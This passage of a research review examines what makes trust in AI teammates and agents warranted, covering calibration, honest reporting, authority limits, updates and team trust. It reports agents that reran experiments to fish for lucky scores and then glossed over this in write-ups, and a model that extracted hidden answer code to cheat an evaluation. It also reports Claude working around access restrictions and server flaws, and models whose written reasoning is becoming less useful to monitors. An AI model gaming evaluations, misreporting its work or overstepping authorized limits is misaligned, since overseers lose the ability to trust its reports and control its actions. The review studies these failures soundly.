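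Trust also did not become better calibrated as people worked through the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. Which of five sets of cases a person saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the introductions added about 3 percent. Some of the effect of the case sets is arithmetic, because if everyone gave a rating of 0.70 regardless of what they saw, they would look well calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70 percent of the time and badly calibrated on one where it was right half the time. The set of cases explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

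The participants also had little chance to learn from the cases, because nobody told them the correct diagnoses. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed such feedback to tell a good AI adviser from a bad one.

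## What must an AI teammate do to deserve trust and keep beliefs about it accurate?

An AI can help people judge an answer, even without explaining it, by stating how likely the answer is to be right. When the AI works unsupervised for hours, people also depend on it to report accurately what it did, stay within what they authorized, and behave much the same from day to day. People's own biases affect these judgements, but the AI's conduct determines what evidence they have.

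### Confidence that matches accuracy

Language models often contain better information about their own reliability than their users get. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o). The researchers used the probabilities a model assigned to possible answers as a measure of its confidence. Participants, who never saw these probabilities, read a question and the model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

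Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers with 70 percent confidence are right. To measure how far it falls short, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|.

Besides being well calibrated, an AI teammate needs to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call discrimination. If Ruth's coding agent says it is 75 percent sure of every change, and 75 percent of its changes work, it is perfectly calibrated, but she still doesn't know which changes to read.

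People did worse than the models on both measures. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Discrimination can be measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The rate was 75 to 78 percent for the models' confidence and only 59 to 60 percent for people's, when guessing would give 50. People who thought they knew a topic well were no better at judging the AI's answers on it. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. People would probably overestimate a model less on easier questions.

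The wording of the explanations accounts for part of the gap. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their real confidence. People trusted the answer more with each increase in stated confidence. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, although the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model with sensible internal confidence writes overconfident text. The people who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, and once a model has chosen an answer, it may continue with whatever text best supports it.

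The researchers estimated the effect of honest wording from existing ratings, keeping only those for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They did not run a trial in which people saw matched wording throughout. In the ratings they kept, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but people's own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the AI's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the AI was right on 39 percent of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who can act on it, and these participants could not read the code or run another test, as Ruth can.

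Models' confidence still only partly separates their right answers from their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of factual questions and finds that models' confidence mostly scores between 0.70 and 0.85 on the same measure of discrimination, where 1 is perfect. A model that avoids errors by declining to answer therefore also withholds many right answers. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time must withhold more than half of its right answers to get down to 5 percent. Out of 100 questions, it would give about 37 right answers and 2 wrong ones and decline the other 61. If it instead answered and stated its doubts, the right answers would remain available, but people would need to check the doubtful ones. A standing warning that the system can make mistakes, like the one in Ding and colleagues' chatbot,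 can't show people which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer.

Agents also need accurate confidence to make their own decisions. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that an agent repeatedly has to decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help. Small chances of error add up over a long job. If an agent is rightly 95 percent sure of each of ten steps and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 60 percent chance of getting all ten right.

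### Honest reports of its own work

When an agent works alone for days, its write-up may be the only part of the work anyone reads. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents could invent a new method for training language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Their methods had to beat a strong existing one, and the researchers also compared them with a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method trained more slowly, and after adjusting for this, the researchers found that it achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

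The agents' write-ups made their results look better than they were. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both agents also described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

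Reruns can make a useless method look good. If a method has no effect and its scores vary by chance around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the baseline on average. Ruth could have the same problem with an unreliable test that a faulty refund function passes one time in five. If the agent runs the test ten times, the function has an 89 percent chance of passing at least once, and the agent can then truthfully report that it passed.

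Owen and Bye likewise say that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. They could not tell whether the agents were cheating on purpose, confused or incoherent, but a reader would have been misled in any case. The test covered one research problem and a few models, so it doesn't show how common such reports are. Newer models were not clearly more candid. GPT-6 Astra built its method on the human method, which it had probably learned of in training, and did not mention doing so.

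Even an outside evaluation is inconclusive if the agent can cheat on it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability therefore depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. METR adds that a model's instructions may also affect how often it cheats.

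If an agent's report looks the same whether the work succeeded or failed, trust based on the report is unwarranted, like Daniel's trust in fluent summaries. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter, argue that a confident wrong number is worse than honest uncertainty because "nobody downstream can tell the difference".

Epoch AI's researchers could tell because they had the agents' written reasoning, but that check may become weaker. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Ruth would be safer relying on records that the agent does not write. For example, if the test system logs every run, she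 can see that the refund function failed nine times before it passed.

### Staying within authority

An honest report comes too late if the agent has already acted without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude, the company's AI, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The cases Anthropic describes in detail arose in everyday work such as searching the web and filling in forms, not in hacking tests.

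Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Persistence is also much of what makes an agent useful. Ruth wants hers to try another approach when a build fails, but it has to distinguish faults to get past from limits that somebody set on purpose. A server timeout is usually a fault, but a request for a password the agent doesn't have is a limit.

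Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures with clearer instructions that stated each task's target, permitted actions and network boundaries. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and automatic classifiers. It also switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it had checked its safeguards. In *TeamBench*, AI verifiers overstepped their role less often when the operating system enforced the limits of that role.

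Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That is reassuring about the past, but an agent that works around a minor restriction may also work around an important one. Users also can't tell from a list of cases how often to expect such behaviour.

People may object to an agent's actions even when they have no complaint about its work. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated it from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

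| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which is regret that the agent acted without authorization, not regret about how well it did the task. They say it arises because an email reaches someone else and cannot be taken back. A mistake in the submission check could have harmed a student more, but there the agent only gave advice, which the student could verify before acting on it.

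The evidence that permission mattered more than errors is weaker than this suggests. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some students may have trusted the agent less because they thought it had done the job badly. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the email was the first task in which the agent's actions affected someone else. Sending the email was also part of the task, so the agent had not exceeded its instructions. One student admitted asking the agent to send it but still thought there should be a safeguard.

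That student's objection makes sense if permission to send an email does not cover whatever text the agent might write. In contract terms, the students had assumed an unstated condition that they would see the text first. The schedule task is a clearer case of an agent doing more than people expected. The schedule was useful, but eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their directory, and one complained that it had not mentioned this.

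*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults and found that people often favoured this kind of arrangement, in which an AI does much of a task while a person keeps oversight or the final decision. But frequent requests for approval take time. If Ruth would want to change one email in fifty, and each of those would take an hour to put right after it was sent, previews save her at most 72 seconds per email on average. She can check a short email in that time, but previewing every file the agent opens would not be worth it. Pochampally and colleagues also warn that people may set permissions too loosely or too strictly if they have too many to consider.

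### Keeping old strengths after an update

An agent can become harder to trust correctly even as it improves. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts, with 95 percent accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. Then an update raises its accuracy to 98 percent, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Her belief about the AI is now false, and she has had no sign that she should revise it.

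To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

An update's compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right, so it is 1 if the update brings no new errors. In an assembly-line game with a simulated AI called Marvin, a worker earns 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict and loses 16 for accepting a wrong one. If she knows which 80 of 100 objects Marvin gets right and accepts its verdicts only on those, she earns 320 cents. Suppose an update makes Marvin right about 85 objects, but all 15 of its errors are among the 80 she trusts. Compatibility is then 65/80, or 0.81, and if she carries on as before, she earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. If the update had corrected five old errors without adding any, she would still earn 320 cents,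 and 340 once she noticed the improvement.

An update of this kind also lowered scores in the actual experiment. Halfway through the 150 objects, it raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, but workers had to learn the AI's weaknesses again.

Bansal and colleagues also tested ordinary machine-learning methods on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They trained one version of each system on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The version trained on more data was always better overall, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means the new version gets wrong 60 percent of the cases the old version got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these scores may be lower than usual, but they show that improving accuracy doesn't guarantee compatibility.

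Developers can train for it. Training normally reduces a "loss", a number that grows with a system's errors. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, so that the system reduces

loss on all cases + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right.

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. Raising it improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

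The score treats all new errors alike, although errors surprise people only where they trusted the AI. Bansal and colleagues also define a score that counts only those cases, but a developer needs to know what each user believes to use it. A coding agent's success varies even on the same job, so a developer would have to compare success rates by type of job. A list of the jobs that the updated agent does worse might be enough for Ruth, who could then change her belief when the agent changes.

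### How far good conduct carries over

Even without an update, an agent may behave differently because its situation has changed. AI companies train their models to be honest and to respect limits, but they can't train them on every situation that will arise. The better this training carries over to a new situation, the more a good record supports trust there.

Some training improves a model's behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that after they trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Anthropic also trained models on stories in which AIs behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why. According to The Jerusalem Post, the new material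 explained the principles behind good behaviour as well as demonstrating it. When Kutasov and colleagues instead trained a model on cases much like those in the test, it did better on the test but not on separate audits, so a model can pass a test of good conduct without behaving better elsewhere.

Lindsey's assessment in December 2026 was less encouraging. He wrote that alignment training, which aims to give a model good values and conduct, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Similarly, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on the company's original tests, in which models had resorted to blackmail, but describes other failures in new scenarios, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

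However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers had already defined these failures and could measure them. Training against deception may well reduce it in many settings but still do nothing about a failure nobody has thought to test for.

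The agent's record of 200 honest changes to the refund code is therefore good evidence that its next change to that code will be honest. It is weaker evidence about what the agent will do with access to the live payment system, where it may meet new obstacles. Ruth can extend its permissions gradually, so that she sees how it behaves in the new setting while its mistakes can still do little harm.

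### Recovering from a failure

Even a trustworthy agent will sometimes fail, and people then have to decide how much less to trust it. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) in which failures lowered trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raised it. This may sound like protection against overtrust, but it isn't much. Suppose each success adds 1 point of trust and each failure removes 1.5. If the agent succeeds with probability p, trust changes on average by

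p − 1.5(1 − p) = 2.5p − 1.5 points per job.

This is positive whenever p is above 0.6, so someone who reacted this way would eventually trust an agent completely even if it failed three times in ten.

Kalluri's own computer simulation produced a more extreme result, with trust highest in a scenario where an unreliable robot completed only 33.4 percent of its tasks. Because this result depends on the simulation's assumptions, which included ways for trust to recover after failures, it is a warning about what could happen rather than evidence about real teams.

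Kalluri also summarises experiments on repairing trust in robots. In one by Esterwood and Robert, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three failures. Apologies worked better with people who thought robots capable of emotion. In another study, robots that admitted a failure unprompted kept 41 percent more trust than robots that explained it afterwards. These figures are rough at best, because they are second-hand and Kalluri gives the size of the meta-analysis as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. They also concern robots rather than coding agents.

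Such experiments usually count a repair as successful if trust recovers. But an apology doesn't make the robot more reliable, so a recovery caused by an apology alone is unwarranted. Suppose Ruth discovers that her agent has deleted a failing test. A useful response would be to restore the test, identify any others the agent has deleted, and prevent a repeat, for example by restricting the agent's access to the test folder. Her trust can then recover as the agent builds a new record.

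How far her trust should fall depends on what the failure reveals. If she expects 90 percent of the agent's changes to work, one ordinary bug in ten changes gives her no reason to trust it less. But a single deleted test can justify a large drop in trust, because it casts doubt on every change she had counted as a success for passing its tests.

### Asking questions and noticing stale plans

An agent can prevent some failures by asking what a person meant. Language models do this too rarely, according to research that Lindley and colleagues cite. In a 2024 study by Shaikh and others, models wrote turns in existing conversations. They made fewer attempts than people to establish mutual understanding, and seemed to presume it instead. Other studies found that models can fail to ask clarifying questions, or can clear up an ambiguous word but miss a deeper disagreement about the task.

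The reason is uncertain. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers in training prefer detailed ones. If so, they may also prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, which would teach models to guess instead of ask, but this is conjecture. Users also contribute to the problem because they tend to give AI models little feedback, and often poor feedback.

Teams can make an agent's questions part of their routine. Lindley and colleagues studied a scientific team whose agent asked structured questions, one at a time, before it began an analysis. Three members gave three different answers to one question. They had not known that they disagreed, so the question improved the agent's instructions and also helped the members understand one another.

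Agreement reached this way does not last by itself. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding and acts on it, members' understandings diverge as the work changes, and the team has to rebuild agreement. Members of a machine-learning team they studied believed they were pursuing the same objective but understood its priorities differently, and often found this out only at the next meeting. AI agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

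Records did not prevent this in the researchers' own team, which stored its goals, plans and 186 meeting transcripts where both people and agents could use them. The agents consulted the written goals first, but the team often changed its thinking in meetings without updating those goals. An agent could follow its instructions and still do work that nobody wanted any more. Agents can also depart from instructions that are still current. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists "instruction drift" among five recurring failures of agents that worked on research problems for six days.

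Lindley and colleagues propose that systems prompt a check at "consequential moments", when an action depends on a plan that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Suppose the shop's plan says that the agent will rename a database column on Friday. On Wednesday, Ruth and Daniel agree in conversation to wait a week, but nobody edits the plan. The agent could fix a spelling mistake in a comment without asking, but it should ask whether the plan still holds before it renames a column that other programs read.

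The proposal is plausible but untested. Lindley and colleagues developed it from their own experience and two small studies of teams, and they describe these cases as illustrations rather than confirmation. It also requires the agent to suspect that a plan is out of date before it can ask, which is a hard judgement to make.

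## How does trust between two partners relate to trust in a whole team?

A person can be right to trust each member of a team but wrong to trust the whole team, because the team's reliability also depends on how its members divide the work. Suppose Ruth, Daniel and their coding agent each write one part of a release, and each gets their part right 90 percent of the time. If the release works only when all three parts are right, and their mistakes are independent, it works 73 percent of the time. If all three instead check the same change, and each independently notices 90 percent of faults, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all of them.

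### Individuals, pairs and the team

Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024) propose in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* that a team member can trust another member, a pair of members, or the team as a whole. Every member, human or AI, both gives and receives trust. Their example is a team of two people and two AIs. Each member can trust the other three, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 one-way trust relations between members, and a team of ten has 90.

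Members also form beliefs about pairs they don't belong to. If Daniel notices that Ruth rereads everything the agent writes, he learns something about their working relationship, and he may start to doubt the agent or the team. In a team of four, each member can form a view of three colleagues, six pairs and the team as a whole.

For each of these, Ulfert and colleagues separate a belief about how trustworthy it is from a belief about the trust relationship. Daniel may think that Ruth and the agent both do good work, but that Ruth doesn't trust the agent. If the team works badly, a manager would respond differently to a weak agent than to a good agent that Ruth distrusts.

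The framework is a set of propositions with no experiment to test them. It covers how trust in a team begins but not how it changes, and it has no rule for combining the members' views into one figure. Ulfert and colleagues point out that researchers usually express a person's trust as an average of questionnaire ratings and an AI's as a percentage, and that nobody knows how to compare the two or how to weight them.

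Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, assume as a working hypothesis that the weakest component limits trust in the whole system. They draw a team as a network in which each member estimates the others' capability, predictability and integrity. In their account, a task that needs only some members depends only on trust among those members, and trust need only be high enough for the mission to go ahead. The weakest-component rule roughly fits the three-part release, although the team there does worse than its weakest member. It doesn't fit the three checkers, because a poor checker does little harm when two good ones look at the same change.

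### What experiments on team trust have found

Ulfert and colleagues searched the literature from 2000 to 2021 and found 186 articles, but only four dealt with mutual trust in a human-AI team or trust in the team as a whole. Two of the four were theoretical. In the other two, which were experiments, researchers asked individuals how much they trusted one teammate or the team.

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, ran two experiments, one with pairs and one with teams of three. According to PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*, the first paired a designer with a software developer presented as either a person or an AI. The developer was always a participant, trained to communicate like an AI when presented as one. People trusted the supposed AI less. The second experiment, with 318 participants, added a marketing expert.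 In these teams of three, the researchers found no difference in team trust between all-human teams and teams with an AI.

In both kinds of three-member team, people who saw a teammate as more trustworthy and more like themselves trusted that teammate more, and in turn trusted the team more. This supports the idea that team trust develops from trust in individuals. But the "AI" had a human's abilities, and the study measured how much people trusted it, not whether that trust was warranted.

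A team may trust an AI member without feeling much like a team. RC Trust's *When AI joins a team, team dynamics change* describes an experiment in which pairs brainstormed and then gained a third member, either a person or an AI. The groups that gained an AI felt less connected and identified less with the team than those that gained a person.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If Ruth and Daniel both expect the agent to succeed 75 percent of the time, their average is the same as if one expected 95 percent and the other 55. Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush, in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, call the spread of trust within a team "dispersion" and cite evidence that wide dispersion harms the performance of human teams. They expect it to do less harm, and perhaps some good, where people feel safe speaking up, because members then explain why they differ. Nobody had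 tested this in human-AI teams when they wrote. A narrow spread can still mean that everyone overtrusts the agent.

### How trust spreads

People partly base their trust in an AI on how their teammates treat it. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports an online experiment and an observational study in which participants could earn money. In both, a human teammate's trust in an AI strongly predicted the participant's own trust in it. This relationship disappeared when participants considered the human teammate less trustworthy.

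*TIP* (Trust Inference and Propagation; Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) models this kind of influence mathematically. Like the Beta-Binomial model, it keeps running totals of good experiences (α) and bad ones (β), but it does so for each person-robot pair. The person's expected trust in the robot is α / (α + β).

When a person works with the robot herself, the totals change according to its results:

α increases by s × (its success rate), and β increases by f × (its failure rate).

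The numbers s and f represent how strongly she reacts to successes and failures. When she only hears how much a teammate trusts the robot, the change depends on the gap between the teammate's trust and her own. If the teammate trusts the robot more than she does,

α increases by ŝ × (her trust in the teammate) × (the gap).

If the teammate trusts it less, β increases in the same way, with f̂ in place of ŝ.

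Suppose Daniel has an α of 9 and a β of 1 for the coding agent, so his trust in it is 0.90. Ruth tells him hers is 0.60. If he trusts Ruth at 0.8 and his f̂ is 5, β increases by 5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2, and his trust in the agent falls to 9/11.2, or 0.80. If he trusted Ruth at only 0.2, it would fall to 0.87. The model is therefore consistent with the finding that people discount the opinion of a colleague they don't trust.

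To test the model, Guo, Yang and Shi had 15 pairs of people search for threats with two simulated drones, one 90 percent accurate and the other 60 percent. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, chosen at random, and rated it. The two then exchanged ratings, and each rated the drone the other had used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version that left out the ratings people received from their partners had errors of 0.085 and 0.107.

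Hearing a partner's rating evidently affected people's trust, but the comparison gives the full model some unfair advantage. The researchers fitted each model to the same ratings they used to measure its error, and the full model had two more adjustable numbers for each person and drone. A stricter test would have been to predict the ratings people gave in later sessions. The model also fit some people's ratings poorly because their trust swung back and forth.

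If people update as the model describes, they can come to agree without learning anything. Suppose Ruth repeats her 0.60 a week later, having seen no new work by the agent. Daniel's trust falls again, from 0.80 to 0.75, and with enough repetition it would approach 0.60. The formula also doesn't account for how much Ruth knows. Her opinion counts the same after two jobs as after 200, and Daniel's trust in her determines its weight even if she is a poor judge of the agent. The drone experiment could not show whether people treat repetition as evidence, because every rating followed a new session.

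The model further assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully and as a single number, which leaves out which jobs the robot does badly.

An AI may also influence people who don't trust it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), teams with an unhelpful AI resisted its language on the main points of their task but still picked it up on side issues. This happened even when the AI was a fixed script that could not respond to them.

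### When an AI judges people

An agent that shares work with people has to estimate when it can rely on them. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, call this "artificial trust". In practice it may be only a number in the agent's program that represents how likely a person is to do a task. In their simplest example, an agent that needs help should trust a person who is idle and close by more than one who is busy and far away. Ulfert and colleagues imagine an AI on a nursing team that has to judge which nurses are still fit to work in an emergency after a night shift.

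Some researchers object to calling an agent's estimate of a person's trustworthiness "trust" because they think only people can trust. Whatever it is called, the estimate matters and is hard to get right. If Daniel approves a change within two minutes, he may be careless, or the change may be only one line long. The agent may also see only part of what he does, and it cannot observe honesty or goodwill in any single action. Tielman and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed measure of trustworthiness to check the estimate against. They suggest judging it partly by whether it improves the team's work.

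An agent can do harm by trusting a person too much or too little. If it overestimates how carefully Daniel reviews, it may leave a doubtful change for him to catch. If it underestimates him, it may ignore a correct instruction or stop sending him work, and then it will see no evidence that it was wrong. Tielman and colleagues think designers may want agents to err toward trusting people too much, especially in morally sensitive situations. That seems right for decisions that people should make, such as whether to refund a customer. It is riskier to overestimate people's attention, because an agent that assumes Daniel has read everything will give him too little warning.

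A wrong estimate can also harm the person it describes. Ulfert and colleagues suggest that their framework could help organisations detect untrustworthy team members. A manager who saw a low score for Daniel might not know that it came from a few quick approvals of one-line changes.

### Finding out who holds a false belief

Besides estimating people's reliability, an AI could look for misunderstandings between them. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) describes ToMCAT, a program built to do this. It observed teams of three people as they searched a collapsed office building in Minecraft for victims. Players could leave numbered markers by a room to tell the others what was inside. For two players, marker 1 meant no victim and marker 2 meant an ordinary victim. The third player's instructions swapped these meanings. Nobody told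 the players that their instructions might differ.

ToMCAT tried to work out which player had the different instructions. It recorded when a victim appeared on each player's screen and which marker the player then placed. It used these records to update its beliefs about which instructions each player had received and which meaning the team had settled on.

A simplified calculation shows how. At first, each player has a one in three chance of being the odd one out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who has just seen a victim puts down marker 1 with a probability of 80 percent if she has the swapped instructions and 20 percent if she doesn't. After one player does this, the probability that she is the odd one out is

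(1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 0.67.

If she does it again, the probability rises to 0.89.

The researchers developed and tested the program on 52 missions and compared it with human observers on 12 more. It identified the player significantly more often than chance and about as well as the observers did. The researchers did not have ToMCAT correct anyone's belief.

The program's assumptions could easily fail outside the game. It assumed that players noticed every victim on their screens, and that a marker placed long after a player saw a victim meant the room was empty. It would have misinterpreted a player who used marker 1 for rooms full of rubble. The program was also told in advance that exactly one player had different instructions and what they were, but nobody can give an office agent a list of its colleagues' possible misunderstandings.

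An AI that acted on such an estimate too early could create a false belief instead of removing one. If it told the player that she had the markers backwards when its estimate was only 0.67, it would be wrong one time in three. Asking her what she thinks marker 1 means would be safer.

In addition, the third player's belief is false only because it differs from what the other two believe. Marker 1 means whatever the team uses it to mean, so the third player is the natural one to correct. This doesn't work for facts about the world, because the majority can be wrong. If Daniel and another developer wrongly believe that the coding agent is good at refund code, and Ruth knows that it isn't, a program that corrected whoever disagreed with the majority would correct Ruth.

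### What it means when two AIs agree

Agreement strongly influences people who consult more than one AI. In a trivia tournament run by Gor and colleagues, 23 experienced players in nine teams made 1,440 decisions about answers after consulting two AIs. The teams' own first guesses were right 42.8 percent of the time, and an AI picked at random was right 59.4 percent of the time. After discussion, the teams were right 81.7 percent of the time, compared with the 77.6 percent they would have scored by always choosing the better of the two AI answers with hindsight.

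Overall, teams rarely made mistakes in relying on the AIs. Teams that started with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct AI suggestion 3.9 percent of the time, and teams that started with a right answer gave it up for a wrong suggestion 1.7 percent of the time. Both mistakes were much more common when an AI agreed with a wrong answer from the other AI or the team. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own right answer in more than 10 percent of cases. When one AI repeated the team's wrong guess, teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5 percent of the time. If the 3.9 and 64.5 percent rates cover the same kind of opportunity, this situation made up at most about 6 percent of the total, so the low overall rate partly reflects how rare it was.

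It often makes sense to trust an answer that two AIs agree on. Suppose each AI answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 percent of questions and both are wrong on 4 percent, so when they agree, they are right 64/68, or 94 percent, of the time. The table compares this case with two AIs that share every error, and with two that share every error on half of the questions, for example because they use the same source, and err independently on the rest.

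| How the two AIs' errors are related | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 94% |
| Shared on half of the questions | 84% | 86% |
| Always shared | 100% | 80% |

A person who sees only the AIs' answers may find a pair that always agrees more reassuring, even though that pair's answers give her the least information.

Agreement is stronger evidence on open questions such as trivia, because there are many possible wrong answers. If wrong guesses are spread evenly over ten answers, two independent AIs that are each right 80 percent of the time will be right 99 percent of the time when they agree. In the tournament, teams gave the AIs' agreement as the reason for 54.8 percent of the revisions whose reasons the researchers coded, and those revisions were always right. This seems inconsistent with teams sometimes giving up right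 answers when both AIs were wrong, unless they gave other reasons in those cases. Revisions based on the AIs' stated confidence were right only 52.3 percent of the time.

The same reasoning casts some doubt on Gor and colleagues' view that confirmation bias explains the 64.5 percent. Suppose a team and one AI give the same answer, the other AI gives a different one, and one of the two answers is right. With the tournament's average accuracies, independent errors and ten equally likely wrong answers, the shared answer would be right about 88 percent of the time. Sticking with it would usually be the better choice, but the 64.5 percent comes only from cases where the shared answer was wrong. Some of the teams were probably biased, but the figure alone doesn't show how many.

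Teams got better at using the AIs over the tournament. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1 to 75.0 percent. Teams had more trouble deciding when to let an AI answer without consulting them. Only 9 percent of their decisions to mute an AI came at the best moment, and most of the rest came too late. Decisions that came too early were rarer but further from the best moment, at almost ten questions out of twenty on average.

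### When nobody looks after the whole

Teams can also go wrong even when every member does its own job properly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of copies of the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the standard team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another.

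One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

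The teams usually chose less safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

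Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because it seems to be someone else's job. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the assembled program, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it when they did. Some left the problem to another agent or explained it away. People often want an agent to stay within its assigned task. But if every programmer looks after only its own part, each can keep its contract even though no contract covers the whole program.

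The table gives the results of several remedies the researchers tried on the sepsis task, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of each gain disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the standard team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, finding harm and fixing |
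|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26.4 | 76% |
| Written safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety document and agent in charge | 31.8 | 62% |

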